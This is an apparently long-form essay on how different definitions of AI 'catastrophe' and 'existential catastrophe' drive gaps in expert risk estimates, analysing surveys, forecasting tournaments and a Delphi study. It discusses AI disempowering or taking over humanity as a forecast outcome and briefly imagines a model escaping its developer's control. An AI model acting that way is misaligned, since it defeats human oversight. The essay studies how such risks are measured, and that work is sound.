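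Each of them then describes the events they had in mind. Ruth was thinking of an attack or accident that kills at least a million people, and Omar was thinking of human extinction. This gives them two sentences to consider:

- By the end of 2050, AI will have caused an event that killed at least a million people.
- By the end of 2050, AI will have caused human extinction.

Next, they compare their views on both sentences. If they both think that a million deaths are likely and extinction is unlikely, they agree about the future, and their dispute was wholly verbal. If Omar thinks a million deaths are also unlikely, they disagree about the future too. But settling that disagreement would not end the original argument, because even if Ruth convinced Omar that a million people would die, he still would not call it a catastrophe. Chalmers calls this kind of dispute partly verbal.

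Ruth and Omar may also use words in the new sentences differently, in which case they repeat the process. Suppose they both expect a war in which both armies use AI to choose targets and two million people die. Ruth says AI will have caused the deaths, and Omar says the generals will have. If they ban "caused", they can ask whether the war would have killed a million people if neither army had used AI. They might disagree about that too, but that dispute would be about how wars work.

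Finally, they can call Ruth's meaning catastrophe₁ and Omar's catastrophe₂. If they argue about which is the real kind, Chalmers would advise them to ask what they need the concept for. A health ministry deciding how many hospital beds to keep in reserve needs catastrophe₁, because spare beds are no use after extinction. A philosopher studying what humanity could lose may need catastrophe₂.

Banning the disputed word can also reveal a disagreement that is about neither words nor facts. Suppose Ruth and Omar both expect AI systems with excellent lives to replace humanity. Ruth thinks this would destroy most of what matters, and Omar thinks it would destroy very little. They still disagree after banning "catastrophe", because they have different values. If they also banned "matters", "value" and "good", they might be unable to say what they disagree about, but they would still disagree. Some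 definitions of existential catastrophe depend on such values.

### How much of a gap comes from words

Chalmers designed the test for claims that people either accept or reject. Experts on AI risk often give probabilities instead, so readers may want to know how much of the gap between two probabilities comes from defining the risk differently. The following illustration uses invented figures.

Expert A thinks there is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction and a 15% chance that it permanently disempowers people without killing them all. A counts both outcomes as existential catastrophes, so A reports a risk of 20%. Expert B puts the same two chances at 1% and 10% but counts only extinction, so B reports a risk of 1%. Their reported risks differ by 19 percentage points.

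| Definition in use | A's probability | B's probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert's own | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| B's: extinction only | 5% | 1% | 4 points |
| A's: extinction or permanent disempowerment | 20% | 11% | 9 points |

If both experts use B's definition, their estimates still differ by 4 points, so 4 of the 19 points come from different beliefs and 15 from different definitions. If both use A's definition, 9 points come from beliefs and 10 from definitions. Both calculations are correct. They give different results because the experts differ by 4 points about extinction and by 5 points about disempowerment, and only A's definition includes disempowerment.

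Those 5 points come from beliefs and definitions together, because A counts disempowerment and also considers it more likely than B does. Splitting them equally would attribute 6.5 points to beliefs and 12.5 to definitions, but an equal split is only a convention.

The size of the disagreement also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or ratios. A's reported risk is 20 times B's, but the ratio would fall to 5 if both used B's definition and to about 1.8 if both used A's. A's definition therefore leaves the larger disagreement in percentage points but the smaller one in ratios. Percentage points are more useful to someone who multiplies probability by harm to decide how much to spend on prevention. When both probabilities are small, ratios may better reflect how differently two experts read the evidence, because it takes much stronger evidence to move a person from 1% to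 5% than from 51% to 55%.

The claim that "most of this disagreement is verbal" is therefore unclear unless the person making it says which definition they are holding fixed and how they are measuring the gap. Asking experts for a separate probability for each outcome is safer. If the outcomes don't overlap, readers can add up the probabilities of those that fit whichever definition they prefer. Forecasting researchers have come close to running Chalmers's test by giving sceptical and concerned forecasters the same definition.

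### Whether experts can settle the meaning

Another way to end a verbal dispute is to find out what the word means and conclude that one side has misused it. This often works for technical words, because people can use them correctly without knowing much about the things they refer to. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech, yet when he said "elm" he was talking about elms.

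Putnam's explanation was that a community of speakers divides up the work of using a word. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Most people who wear gold rings can't test whether the metal is gold, but they can rely on people who can. Not every word involves this division, and he gave "chair" as an exception.

Tyler Burge, another philosopher, made a related argument in 1979 about a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient is mistaken, because arthritis affects only the joints. But if doctors and other speakers had always used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including his, the same patient, with the same body and history, could have said the same thing and been right.

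By the same reasoning, a voter who worries about "catastrophic AI risk" without a definition in mind may mean whatever the experts mean. But the voter's term then has a single meaning only if the experts agree. A voter who picked up the term from California's law would be worrying about harm to more than 50 people, and one who picked it up from the 2022 forecasting tournament about the death of a tenth of humanity.

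Disagreements among experts about what counts as gold are easier to settle than disagreements about what counts as a catastrophe, because experts can investigate gold's chemistry. Putnam argued that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750, before anyone knew what water was made of. Catastrophes have no similar underlying nature to discover, so no experiment could show that the true threshold had always been a million deaths. Experts can help people estimate how likely a million deaths are, but their knowledge doesn't settle whether that many deaths are enough to count as a catastrophe.

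The philosopher Sally Haslanger applies the division of linguistic labour to social categories. On her account, a term covers agreed examples and everything else of the same type. *Linguistic labor and its division* criticises this as an overgeneralisation and bases the division on social norms and practices instead. Either way, examples would not settle the threshold for a catastrophe. The Black Death meets a threshold set by number of deaths and one set by share of humanity killed, so accepting it as an example doesn't show which measure matters.

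Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, reject the idea that people must defer to experts in order to share a meaning. They argue that Putnam and Burge never held this view, although many philosophers attribute it to them. They also doubt that anyone can say who the relevant experts are:

- A leading authority on arthritis might speak only Mandarin, and so have no influence on the meaning of an English word.
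- A linguist might know the history of the word "arthritis" but nothing about joints.
- An English-speaking doctor seems a better candidate, but doctors can misuse the word too. If only doctors who use it correctly count as experts, then what they say can't be what makes a use correct.

Cappelen and Deutsch add that someone who trusts religious gurus instead of doctors can still use "arthritis" to talk about arthritis. In their view, people use a word to refer to the same thing because of causal and historical links between speakers, whether or not they defer to anyone.

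Identifying the experts is even harder for AI catastrophe. A machine-learning engineer may know how a model behaves, and an epidemiologist may know how a pathogen spreads, but neither has special authority over how many deaths make a catastrophe. People may therefore disagree about whom to follow. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2023), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, study verbal disputes between speakers who disagree about what fixes a word's meaning. For example, one person might treat California's law as the authority on "catastrophic risk" and another might defer to Ord's book. They might not realise that this is why they disagree.

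### When people argue about how to use a word

When no authority can settle a word's meaning, people often keep arguing about it instead of adopting a separate word for each meaning. Gallie (1956) tried to explain why in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. People have argued for generations about what counts as art or democracy, and Gallie thought all sides could have respectable arguments.

Gallie imagined a bowling championship with no scores or judges, in which the champions are simply the team that plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on spin. Supporters of each team call it "the champions" and try to win over everyone else. Gallie called a concept like this "essentially contested", and set five conditions for it:

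1. It credits someone or something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement is complex, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably disagree about which parts of it matter most.
4. It can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and uses the word against theirs.

Gallie saw the obvious objection that the teams might be playing different games, fast bowling and straight bowling, and have confused themselves by using one word for both. He therefore added two conditions to distinguish contested concepts from confused ones. All sides must accept the authority of an original example, such as a team whose play they all admire. It must also be plausible that competition between them helps to preserve or develop what was good about that example. Gallie conceded that the competition might sometimes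 do more harm than good.

"Catastrophe" fits these conditions badly. A catastrophe is not an achievement, though one could extend the first condition to things people want to avoid. The lack of a shared original is a bigger problem. California's legislators did not present their threshold of 50 people as a truer version of Bostrom's idea. "Existential catastrophe" fits better, because Ord, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves all built on Bostrom's work and tried to improve it. In *When I say … essentially contested concept*, Bowker (2026) applies Gallie's idea to arguments about "competence" and "professionalism" in medical education, and stresses that not every contested concept qualifies. When people disagree only about how many deaths make a catastrophe, they are probably using one word for several things, and separate names would help.

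Giving each meaning its own name will not help if both sides want the same name. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes two cooks who have just tasted the same chilli. One calls it spicy and the other says it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and each may be saying something true by their own standard. But cooks usually stop adding spice once they agree that a dish is spicy, so the two are arguing about how hot a dish should be to count as spicy. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, an argument about how people should use a word, made by using the word.

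In politics, people who define a word differently may also disagree about which definition should apply. Suppose one official says that waterboarding is torture and another says that it isn't. The first uses the United Nations definition, which requires severe suffering. The second uses a definition the US Justice Department once used, which required pain as intense as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. Each is right by their own definition, but they still disagree about which one should govern the treatment of prisoners. Similarly, a lobbyist who says that an accident with 60 deaths "isn't a catastrophe" and a legislator who says that it is may agree about the accident but disagree about what the law should require of companies.

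Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, agrees that some disputes about values are of this kind, but argues that Plunkett and Sundell, who hold that speakers negotiate the best use of a word based on its existing social role, get the justification backwards. Their view could be a problem in the torture example, because the main reason to object to waterboarding is the suffering it causes, and that would be just as good a reason if the word "torture" had no role in law. But Plunkett and Sundell can accept that moral views about suffering motivate the argument about the word, because they distinguish the immediate topic of an argument from people's reasons for starting it.

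Speakers may also deny that they are arguing about a word. Plunkett and Sundell don't think this would refute their analysis, because ordinary speakers can be wrong about how language works. That makes the analysis hard to test. One useful check is to imagine the practical question settled. If the cooks would lose interest in what to call the chilli once they agreed to add no more spice, the word matters to them only because of its consequences.

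### What counts as "AI safety"

Researchers are having this kind of argument about the term "AI safety". In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, a view they call the Safety Conception. This covers work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy as well as bioterrorism and uncontrolled AI. It leaves out some ethical questions about AI, such as whether those who use AI to govern others do so legitimately.

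They contrast this with the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harm from future systems. They think many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if asked, but often speak and act as though the Catastrophic Conception were true. Wikipedia's article on AI safety shows both tendencies, first defining the field by harmful consequences in general and then describing it as particularly concerned with existential risks.

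Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue openly about which concept would be best, rather than negotiating it implicitly through how they use the term. A reviewer who rejects a paper on biased hiring software because "this isn't AI safety" may be negotiating implicitly. The reviewer and the author could agree about everything in the paper and still disagree about whether such work deserves a place at the conference.

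The label affects which work researchers read, what funders support and whom governments consult. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should be open to projects that don't mention catastrophe. They also worry that the narrower meaning makes it easier for companies to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation, known as "safety-washing".

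They support the broader meaning partly by pointing out that small and large harms can have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. They also argue that the narrower meaning leads to arbitrary decisions. Two papers could describe similar experiments on current models, but only the one that mentioned future catastrophes would count as AI safety.

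People worried about extinction might object that a broader field would spend less on preventing it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it doesn't. Their answer assumes that people in a broad field would choose projects purely by how much harm they expect them to prevent, so that any restriction on the field could only make things worse. Real funders don't choose so well, and they may neglect dangers that are distant and hard to study unless some institutions specialise in them. The argument gives good reasons not to ignore present harms, but it doesn't show that a single broad field would prevent the most harm.

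If the two sides stopped using the phrase "AI safety", they would still disagree about where the next million dollars should go and who should advise governments. Renaming the field would not satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini either, because they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk from AI, whatever its name. The dispute is therefore only partly about words. Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts, such as which projects would prevent the most harm, and some is about how to weigh a small chance of extinction against harm that is already happening.

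### Cooperating without a shared meaning

People can sometimes work together without settling such arguments. In 1989, the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of the early years of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Amateur naturalists, trappers, university administrators and professional biologists all helped to build the museum, for different reasons.

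Star and Griesemer argued that "boundary objects", such as specimens, maps and standard forms, helped these groups cooperate. Each group could use a boundary object in its own way, but it was stable enough for all of them to recognise. A trapper could record where he had caught an animal without knowing or caring what the biologists hoped to learn about evolution.

Reports of AI incidents could work the same way. If a developer reported that a model had escaped its control, a state official could check whether the developer had followed the law, a security team could look for the flaw, and someone who studies extinction could treat the report as a warning sign. All three would need to agree on what the report should record, but not on what counts as a catastrophe.

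Critics often say the idea of a boundary object is too broad, since nearly anything two groups share could be called one. Shared terms can also hide a disagreement until someone has to make a decision. Officials and researchers can all support "reducing catastrophic risk" and find that they disagree only when they have to divide a budget between preparing for chemical attacks that might kill 60 people and preventing extinction.

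Averaging probabilities can also mislead when people define the same term differently. A's 20% and B's 1% average to 10.5%, but that is not their average estimate for any single outcome. Their average is 3% for extinction alone and 15.5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment.

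## How survey questions fix what experts are estimating

Researchers can ask every expert the same question to avoid averaging answers to different ones. To write that question, they have to turn a broad term such as "AI catastrophe" into a particular cause, outcome and deadline, and choose how experts will express their answers. These choices can change the estimates as much as surveying a different group of experts. Experts may still interpret the same wording differently.

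### Four questions about the worst outcomes

AI Impacts, a research organisation, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the 2023 survey, which is the best known. Its 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

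In its original question, the organisation told respondents to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it called "high-level machine intelligence". Respondents then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

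"Extremely bad" could cover many outcomes besides extinction. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) explained that she added questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" because the level of badness had come to seem ambiguous. Each respondent got one version at random. The table shows the 2023 results, which also appear in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

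| Cause | Outcome | Deadline | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence, assumed to exist | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | None ("in the long run") | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| "Future AI advances" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
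| "Future AI advances" | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace promised the 2024 results soon, but AI Impacts does not appear to have published them.

Researchers' estimates varied widely around the median of 5%. In 2022, a quarter of the researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes no chance, and 48% gave them at least a 10% chance.

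It is also unclear which outcome the 5% refers to. A researcher who put 5% on permanent rule by AI and 0% on extinction would give the same answer as one who did the reverse. Grace acknowledges this in the FAQ, and adds that literal extinction may make up only a small part of the total, because some respondents wrote in other disasters. Newspapers nevertheless reported in January 2024 that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

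The means in the first two rows of the table seem inconsistent. The first question's "extremely bad" category seems at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumes that very powerful AI will exist, so its mean should be higher than the second's, but it is much lower. One possible reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which reminded them of the good ones. Another is that some researchers don't think disempowerment would be extremely bad, perhaps because they imagine benevolent machines in charge.

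### A part that seemed likelier than the whole

The question about failure of control produced the highest median, even though its outcome can't be more probable than the one in the row above. If people's inability to control AI leads to extinction, then AI advances have caused extinction. But AI advances could also cause it in other ways, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) offers two explanations. One is chance, since different people answered the two questions. The other is the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge a specific story more likely than a general one because it better matches what they picture. Grace added that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so a small difference between the groups could have moved it.

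Chance was a reasonable explanation in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each question, but it is a weaker one for 2023, when the same pattern recurred with many more respondents. The 2023 means differed by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. But Grace was right about the median. In 2023, 47% of the people who read "future AI advances" gave at least 10%, compared with 51% of those who read about failure of control. Because most people answer in round numbers, that four-point shift was enough to double the median.

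If the heuristic explains the rest, researchers asked about "future AI advances" thought of fewer routes to disaster than the phrase covers, while the words "inability to control" reminded others of one. A more precise question can therefore produce a higher estimate even though it covers fewer events.

Grace and colleagues found a much larger effect when they asked about automation. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but they didn't give a 50% chance for every occupation until 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers don't know why they are 69 years apart. The questions also differed in other ways. Respondents considered four particular jobs before the question about all occupations, and only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without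 major disruption.

The estimated date also depends on whether respondents give a year or a probability. Those who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

### What critics objected to

Several researchers criticised the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already expect doom, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. He also doubted that respondents had done any careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher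 at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction, what capabilities it would have or when it would have them.

Other critics were concerned about who ran the survey and who responded to it. AI Impacts has received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity's survival. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply.

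Grace answered that it matters whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should find out. She said her colleagues' views vary, and that she had written a detailed case against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct.

Her FAQ defends the survey more fully. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. Researchers who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so worried activists can't have produced that figure.

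AI Impacts also reported results by seniority. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, but 56% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% for all respondents. The figure was lower, at 48%, for those with 20 or more years in their field. These results don't resolve Mitchell's point about the missing ethics conferences, because people who publish there may well see the risks differently.

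Dietterich's objection applies to the original question, but the three newer questions don't include the assumption he objects to, and two of them produced the same median. Van Erven's objection is harder to dismiss. When a question doesn't specify a mechanism, respondents have to supply their own, so their answers may concern quite different disasters. The finding about people who had barely considered the subject is good evidence against one kind of bias, but it also gives van Erven some support. It means that many respondents probably formed an opinion while reading the question, and such opinions are the most likely to depend on its wording.

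Different people can also give very different answers to questions with nearly identical wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a 2026 survey of an audience at Harvard University.

 

Before the event, the audience's median answer fell between 40% and 60%. The paper lists several possible reasons, including that the audience had chosen to attend, that AI had advanced since 2023, and that people picked a range instead of writing a number.

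### The tournament's two thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, tried to define outcomes by how many people died or survived. It asked forecasters about the death of a tenth of humanity and about extinction. Hadshar, writing with the institute, explains that extinction also included a fall in the human population to below 5,000. If 6,000 people survived in bunkers, forecasters who had predicted extinction would be wrong.

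The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly short-term ones in politics and economics. The table gives each group's median probability that AI would cause the outcome by each date.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
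| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For 2100, probability estimates depend about as much on the outcome being forecast as on the group making the forecast. Superforecasters thought a catastrophe was 5.6 times as likely as extinction, and AI experts thought a catastrophe was 5.6 times as likely as superforecasters did. Comparing the experts' 12% for catastrophe with the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction therefore gives a 32-fold difference, but the difference is only 5.6-fold when both groups forecast catastrophe.

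A substantial gap remains, however. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The institute later ran a smaller collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters to find out why.

Adding an assumption changed the estimates too. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put extinction by 2100 at 1% if artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Without that assumption, their median forecast was 0.225%. Experts' estimates rose from 2% without the assumption to 6% with it. Part of the difference could come from the wording, because the later survey asked about "human extinction" without mentioning 5,000 survivors. But the results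 suggest that Dietterich was right to care about what respondents have to assume.

Because the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasters, for dates after 2030 they scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. People with high scores tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that group was only five people. Superforecasters scored well mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and Hadshar notes that they are a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together. A high score may therefore reflect familiarity with superforecasters more than insight into AI.

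### Percentages and "1 in X"

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a survey of the public alongside the tournament. Respondents who gave a percentage had a median estimate of 5% for extinction by 2100. The median was 1 in 15 million when respondents saw examples of unlikely events and answered in the form "1 in X". The first estimate is 750,000 times the second, and people sometimes claim that the form of an answer can change estimates of extinction risk by that factor.

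The respondents were college graduates, not AI researchers or superforecasters. The second version both changed the format and added examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, so the comparison can't show which change had more effect. Someone who thinks AI is less likely to kill everyone than lightning is to kill one person might choose a number in the millions only because of that example.

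Grace gives several reasons in the FAQ to doubt that AI researchers' 5% stands for a much smaller estimate. Someone who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to write a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than the others', although they had probably seen more examples of unlikely events. She adds that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, and that the lower answers might not be more accurate.

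Her first argument counts against rounding, but some people may have no estimate to round. They may just think extinction is unlikely and pick a number that sounds unlikely. On a scale from 0 to 100, they might pick 5, and after reading about lightning, they might pick one in several million. This seems the most natural explanation for the college graduates' answers, because their two medians are too far apart for both to reflect a settled belief. It probably applies less to experts who already had a view, as a member of the institute's staff has suggested, but Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents.

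### Ten kinds of harm on one scale

The 2026 Delphi study defined catastrophe much more broadly than the tournament did. Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included professors, government policymakers, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, and people who manage AI risks for banks and other large companies.

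Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they answered "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over five years by dividing 100 points among five levels (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic). MIT FutureTech has published the full scale, which defines every level for ten kinds of harm. The table summarises the top two levels.

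| Kind of harm | Severe | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Infrastructure | Regional or national collapse | Continental or global collapse |
| Property | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
| Financial loss | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion or more |
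| Environment | Widespread ecosystem collapse or irreversible habitat damage | Continental devastation or global ecological collapse |
| Toxic or malicious content | Large coordinated attacks or mass radicalisation | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide |
| Differential treatment | Systemic oppression or conditions like apartheid | Systemic oppression on a global scale |
| Human and civil rights | Systematic violations affecting up to millions of people | Complete abolition of rights or a global human rights disaster |
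| Democratic norms | Breakdown of institutions and authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
| Privacy | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, or collapse of privacy across a society | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. An event therefore needed to pass only one of the ten thresholds to count as catastrophic. Adding another kind of harm to the definition can only increase the number of events that count, and with it the probability of a catastrophe.

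If current practices continued, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10%. The highest were dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%. Both fell to about 12% if people made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. With those efforts, five risks stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

What experts are estimating depends heavily on the scale. For example, they gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe. Some may have imagined a million deaths, perhaps from false medical advice during a pandemic, while others may have been thinking of a breakdown of truth and trust, which need not kill anyone. The published averages don't show how many experts had each outcome in mind.

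The money threshold is also hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot test because some AI risks already appeared to cause more damage than that each year. The change left a gap between the severe and catastrophic levels, so a $50 billion loss fits neither. It is also unclear from the published scale whether losses add up over the five years. If they do, fraud that cost $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion without any single disaster. Two experts could therefore expect the same frauds but give very different probabilities, because one added up the losses and the other imagined a single event.

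The thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally serious. If authoritarian lock-in is closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, as Saeri and colleagues concede it might be, an expert who gave lock-in a 10% chance was predicting something about 100 times worse than one who gave a million deaths the same chance, but both answers look the same in the results. A $100 billion loss may be less serious than a million deaths, since rich countries can lose that much in a bad hurricane season and recover. The researchers piloted the scale with six experts who talked through their reasoning, but think that only a separate Delphi study could establish which harms are equivalent.

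The scale had no column for harm to AI systems themselves, one of the 24 risks, so the researchers told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Many experts found this difficult. The researchers left the risk out of their charts and warned that its low ratings don't show that experts consider it unimportant.

They also warn against reading too much into the figure of 18 risks. They chose 10% as a convenient reference point, and a small change in the scale could move some risks above or below that point.

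### Why the Delphi figures are so much higher

The lowest of the 24 Delphi figures is at least 14 times the 0.35% that the tournament's AI experts gave for catastrophe by 2030. The real gap is wider, because each Delphi figure covers only one risk, while the tournament's figure covers AI as a whole.

The tournament's estimates give a very rough idea of how much of the gap could come from the Delphi study's lower death threshold. Its AI experts put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2030 at 0.35%, which was 17.5 times their estimate for extinction. If lowering the threshold again, to a million deaths, raised the estimate by the same factor, it would reach about 6%, within the range of the Delphi figures even before counting financial loss or damage to democracy. The second factor could easily be larger or smaller than the first, so the threshold could explain much of the gap, but this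 calculation doesn't show that it does.

The tournament also reported medians, whereas the Delphi study reported means, which a few very high estimates can raise a great deal. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean for extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances" was more than three times the median. A similar gap in the Delphi data would have made its results look much higher than the tournament's even if the same people had answered both.

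The two studies also differ in their dates and experts. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the Delphi study took place three years later. The Delphi experts rated risks in their own specialities, which they may have chosen because those risks worried them. They were not rewarded for accuracy. It is therefore a mistake to attribute the whole gap to experts becoming more worried, or to their using words differently.

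### Disagreeing about what AI can already do

Experts can read the same question differently even when it describes the future in detail. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs LEAP, a panel of experts it surveys repeatedly about AI. In 2025 the institute asked the panel which of three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress, would best match reality.

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can write respectable short stories but not good novels, and it can produce a three-minute song as good as a record label's. Some household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than people. The scenario describes what AI can do at reasonable cost and reliability, whether or not anyone uses it.

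One critic objected that the slow scenario was already close to human-level AI, which left no suitable option for anyone who expected less. A co-author of the panel's report replied that people who expected less could still choose the slow scenario, because the question asked for the "best matching" one. He added that others had complained of the opposite, that AI had already reached the slow scenario. Another participant in the discussion found that claim hard to believe, and asked why the lowest option didn't describe no significant improvement on 2025.

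The dispute makes the answer "slow progress" hard to interpret, because people who disagree about what AI could do in 2025 could give that same answer and mean different things. Someone who thought AI had already reached that level could be predicting five years of stagnation, while someone who thought AI was far below it could be predicting considerable progress.

Some of that disagreement is about facts, such as how many software jobs AI can complete, and better tests can reduce it. AI has improved at long software tasks since the argument took place, which makes that part of the scenario easier to accept. But the scenario also covers songs, robots and cars, with no rule for how many of its parts must come true, so two people could agree about every ability and still disagree about whether AI had reached the scenario. The institute's staff defend the design by arguing that more scenarios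 would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that LEAP includes many narrower questions.

The institute asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but first reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. The two can be very different. Someone who was 51% sure of an unmistakable leap in AI and 49% sure of almost no progress would expect nearly everyone to choose "rapid" in the first case and almost no one in the second, so it isn't obvious which single percentage they should give. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to state that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose rapid progress.

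## Does a shared definition close the gap between sceptics and the concerned?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute gave 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI the same written definition of existential catastrophe. After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and argument, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the median sceptic put it at 0.12%.

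*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, meaning that the two sides worked together to find evidence that would change their minds. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. All of them had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the institute's earlier tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew a lot about AI. The organisers found them through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The organisers expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%.

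People can still disagree this much when they all answer the same question. The organisers chose people who disagreed, though, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far experts in general disagree.

### One definition, read more than one way

Under the definition, an existential catastrophe is either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse is unrecoverable if world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the human population stays below 1 million, for at least a million continuous years starting before 2100. Forecasts can't be scored over a million years, so the figures mainly served to specify what participants should imagine.

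AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022. One sceptic took this to include a nuclear war that broke out because AI had shifted the balance of power. Every human choosing to become a digital being would not count as extinction.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Lowest and highest at the end |
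|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% and 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% and 55% |

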